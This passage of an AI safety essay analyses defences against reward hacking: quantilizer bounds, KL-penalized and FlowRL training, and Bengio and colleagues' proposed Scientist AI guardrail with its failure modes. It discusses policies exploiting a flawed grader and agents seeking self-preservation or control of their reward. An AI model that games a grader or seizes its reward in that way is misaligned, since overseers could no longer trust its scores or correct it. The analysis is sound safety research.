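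Liu and colleagues call the division by length a mild approximation whose effect disappears when answers have similar lengths. Similar lengths remove the unequal treatment of long and short answers, but not the factor L. That remaining factor may explain why the strength of the reward hardly mattered in their tests. Average accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% as the reward's multiplier varied from 1 to 15, which would be expected if the target distribution already contained almost no wrong answers at every setting.

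These mathematics and programming experiments measured accuracy and variety but included no planted exploit, so they provide little evidence about exploitation. FlowRL's objective is so close to ordinary penalized training that there is no strong reason to expect it to resist a flawed grader better than ordinary training does at the same effective penalty.

### Quantilizers

A different approach limits how much more common any behavior can become. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) ranks the behaviors in a base distribution by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the probability, and samples from that fraction in the original proportions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the idea, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock-market winnings even if this causes a crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would instead choose at random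 from the most profitable tenth of what ordinary traders do.

Taylor's bound follows from one inequality. If p is the base distribution and Q is the quantilizer's, discarding everything below the cutoff and rescaling the rest can multiply a behavior's probability by at most 1/q:

Q(y) ≤ p(y)/q.

Multiplying by any cost c(y) that is never negative and summing over all behaviors gives

E_Q[c] ≤ (1/q) E_p[c].

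The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the demonstrators'. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or which behaviors cause it, and no matter how much the score overrates those behaviors.

In the programming example, X reaches this bound exactly, because it is at the top of the ranking:

| q | Share of X | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.770 |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 0.799 |
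| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.798 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.792 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.720 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from mild selection. Discarding the worst tenth of the demonstrations removes C, and any further selection only adds exploits.

The same kind of bound applies to best-of-n selection from the demonstrators, with n in place of 1/q, because a behavior with probability p appears among n samples with probability at most np. With ten samples, it returns X 1% of the time, as the quantilizer does at q = 0.1. Such limits on every behavior's probability also rule out the policies in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, outputs with extreme scores become ten trillion times as common while the KL divergence barely changes. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make them at most ten times as common.

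When scores lie between 0 and 1, the usual KL penalty also prevents any behavior from becoming more than exp(1/β) times as common at the optimum. This limit is about 2.7 at β = 1 but about 10^434 at β = 0.001, which is too large to provide any protection.

The same limit applies to good behavior. If X were a real breakthrough worth 1.0, the quantilizer at q = 0.1 would choose it only 1% of the time and average 0.80, while a maximizer would average 1.0. A solution that one demonstrator in a million would write appears at most once in 100,000 attempts at this setting. Producing it half the time would require a q of at most two in a million, and the guarantee would then allow 500,000 times as much harm as the demonstrators cause. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to tasks where a good human performance is enough.

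The guarantee also limits expected harm only relative to what the demonstrators cause. If that is already unacceptable, a limit ten times higher doesn't help. The guarantee weakens further over a series of decisions, because a quantilizer that selects separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence 1,024 times as likely as it is under the demonstrators. Selecting among complete sequences keeps the factor at 2, but someone has to score each sequence as a whole.

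In practice, the base distribution would come from a predictor, and the quantilizer multiplies the predictor's errors. Suppose the predictor gives X a probability of 1% instead of 0.1% and keeps the other behaviors in proportion. Its log loss rises by only 0.007, which would be hard to notice, but the quantilizer at q = 0.1 now exploits the grader 10% of the time.

### The case for a Scientist AI

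Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop GFlowNets, is also the lead author of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), which proposes separating prediction from action altogether. The paper argues that a system trained to pursue a goal will magnify any small ambiguity in that goal as it becomes more capable, and that it may also acquire dangerous subgoals such as self-preservation, or seize control of its own reward.

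"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" doesn't regard a predictor of human behavior as safe. A system that imitates people can reproduce human deception and self-interest, and could become dangerous by running many copies of itself. The paper proposes a Scientist AI that would explain what people do instead of imitating them. Its world model would generate theories to explain observations, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

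The intended answers are Bayesian. With D for the observed data, each theory T has the posterior probability

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) P(D | T),

which is its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. The probability that an action would cause harm is then the average over all theories, Σ P(T | D) P(harm | T, action). One use of such a system would be as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action whenever this probability is too high.

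This could prevent the kind of failure in the programming example. Suppose two theories explain a grader's past scores equally well, and the less probable one, at 5%, implies that a proposed program merely fools the grader. A system that acted on its most probable theory would approve the program, but a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block it.

Bengio and colleagues give three main reasons for expecting this design to be safer than an agent. First, the training objective doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so training never rewards the system for influencing the events it predicts. Second, the system can answer questions about an imagined world in which it has no influence, to avoid self-fulfilling predictions. Third, the objective has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current models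 become more prone to deception with more training.

A training objective can have a single best solution and still be unsafe. KL-penalized reward training has exactly one optimal policy, and with a weak penalty that policy almost always uses the exploit. More computing power would bring the model closer to that policy. The argument for the Scientist AI therefore depends on whether its training target is right.

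### Missing theories and wrong assumptions

If the prior or the likelihood is wrong, even a perfect sampler reproduces the mistake. For example, if a system wrongly assumes that test scores measure quality without bias, each new record might favor a false theory over the true one by a factor of 1.1. After 100 records, the odds in favor of the false theory would have grown by a factor of almost 14,000. More data and computing power would make the system more confident of the wrong answer. A broad prior that includes biased graders would help, but only if the designers think of that kind of bias or the system can come up with that possibility itself.

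An approximate sampler can also lose theories that belong in the posterior. Dropping the 5% theory in the guardrail example and rescaling the rest gives a reverse KL of only 0.05, yet it changes the estimated probability of harm from 5% to zero. The forward KL would be infinite, but computing it requires samples from the posterior, which the system is supposed to provide. Even an exact sampler can miss rare dangers, since it needs about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a theory with a probability of 1%.

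Research on GFlowNets shows that missing regions are a practical problem. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates a GFlowNet that may draw too many samples from a region it already fits well and misrepresent others that are just as important, even though its training includes random exploration. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* explains why a low training loss can hide this. This 2026 analysis bounds the sum of the forward and reverse KL by an expression proportional to

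√(M × loss),

where M is the largest ratio between how often an ideal set of samples would visit part of the space and how often training visits it. If training visits some part 10,000 times too rarely, the same loss guarantees 100 times less.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues try to correct this by changing how the policy explores. A policy can lower its average error by correcting the probabilities of the paths it samples or by avoiding paths with large errors. Standard GFlowNet training uses only the first way. Their method also reverses the second, making the policy seek out paths with large errors, but only those it gives too little probability. Seeking out all paths with large errors would also reinforce those that are already too common.

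The method reached its targets faster than standard trajectory balance on the paper's benchmarks. It provably converges to the correct distribution in a simplified model where every path has its own adjustable probability, but large neural networks don't meet that condition. Better exploration would help a Scientist AI keep rare theories. It would be harmful if the target were a flawed reward, because an exploit that the policy rarely uses is a high-scoring path with too little probability, which is the kind of path this exploration looks for.

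Bengio and colleagues propose training the system to judge how much to trust its own outputs. This could make a guardrail more cautious on unfamiliar questions. But if a theory never appears in training, its absence produces no error for the system to learn from, so the self-assessment needs checks from outside the sampler.

Another objection is that the networks might need training methods close to the reinforcement learning that the proposal is meant to avoid. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* proves that a GFlowNet objective used in fine-tuning is equivalent to an existing reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty. This does not make a posterior sampler an agent, because its reward would be the log prior plus the log likelihood, calculated from fixed data, and it could not raise that reward by acting on the world. But optimization can still find outputs that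 the calculation scores too highly. If a neural network supplies the likelihood, a theory that exploits the network's errors would look like a good explanation, just as X looks like a good program.
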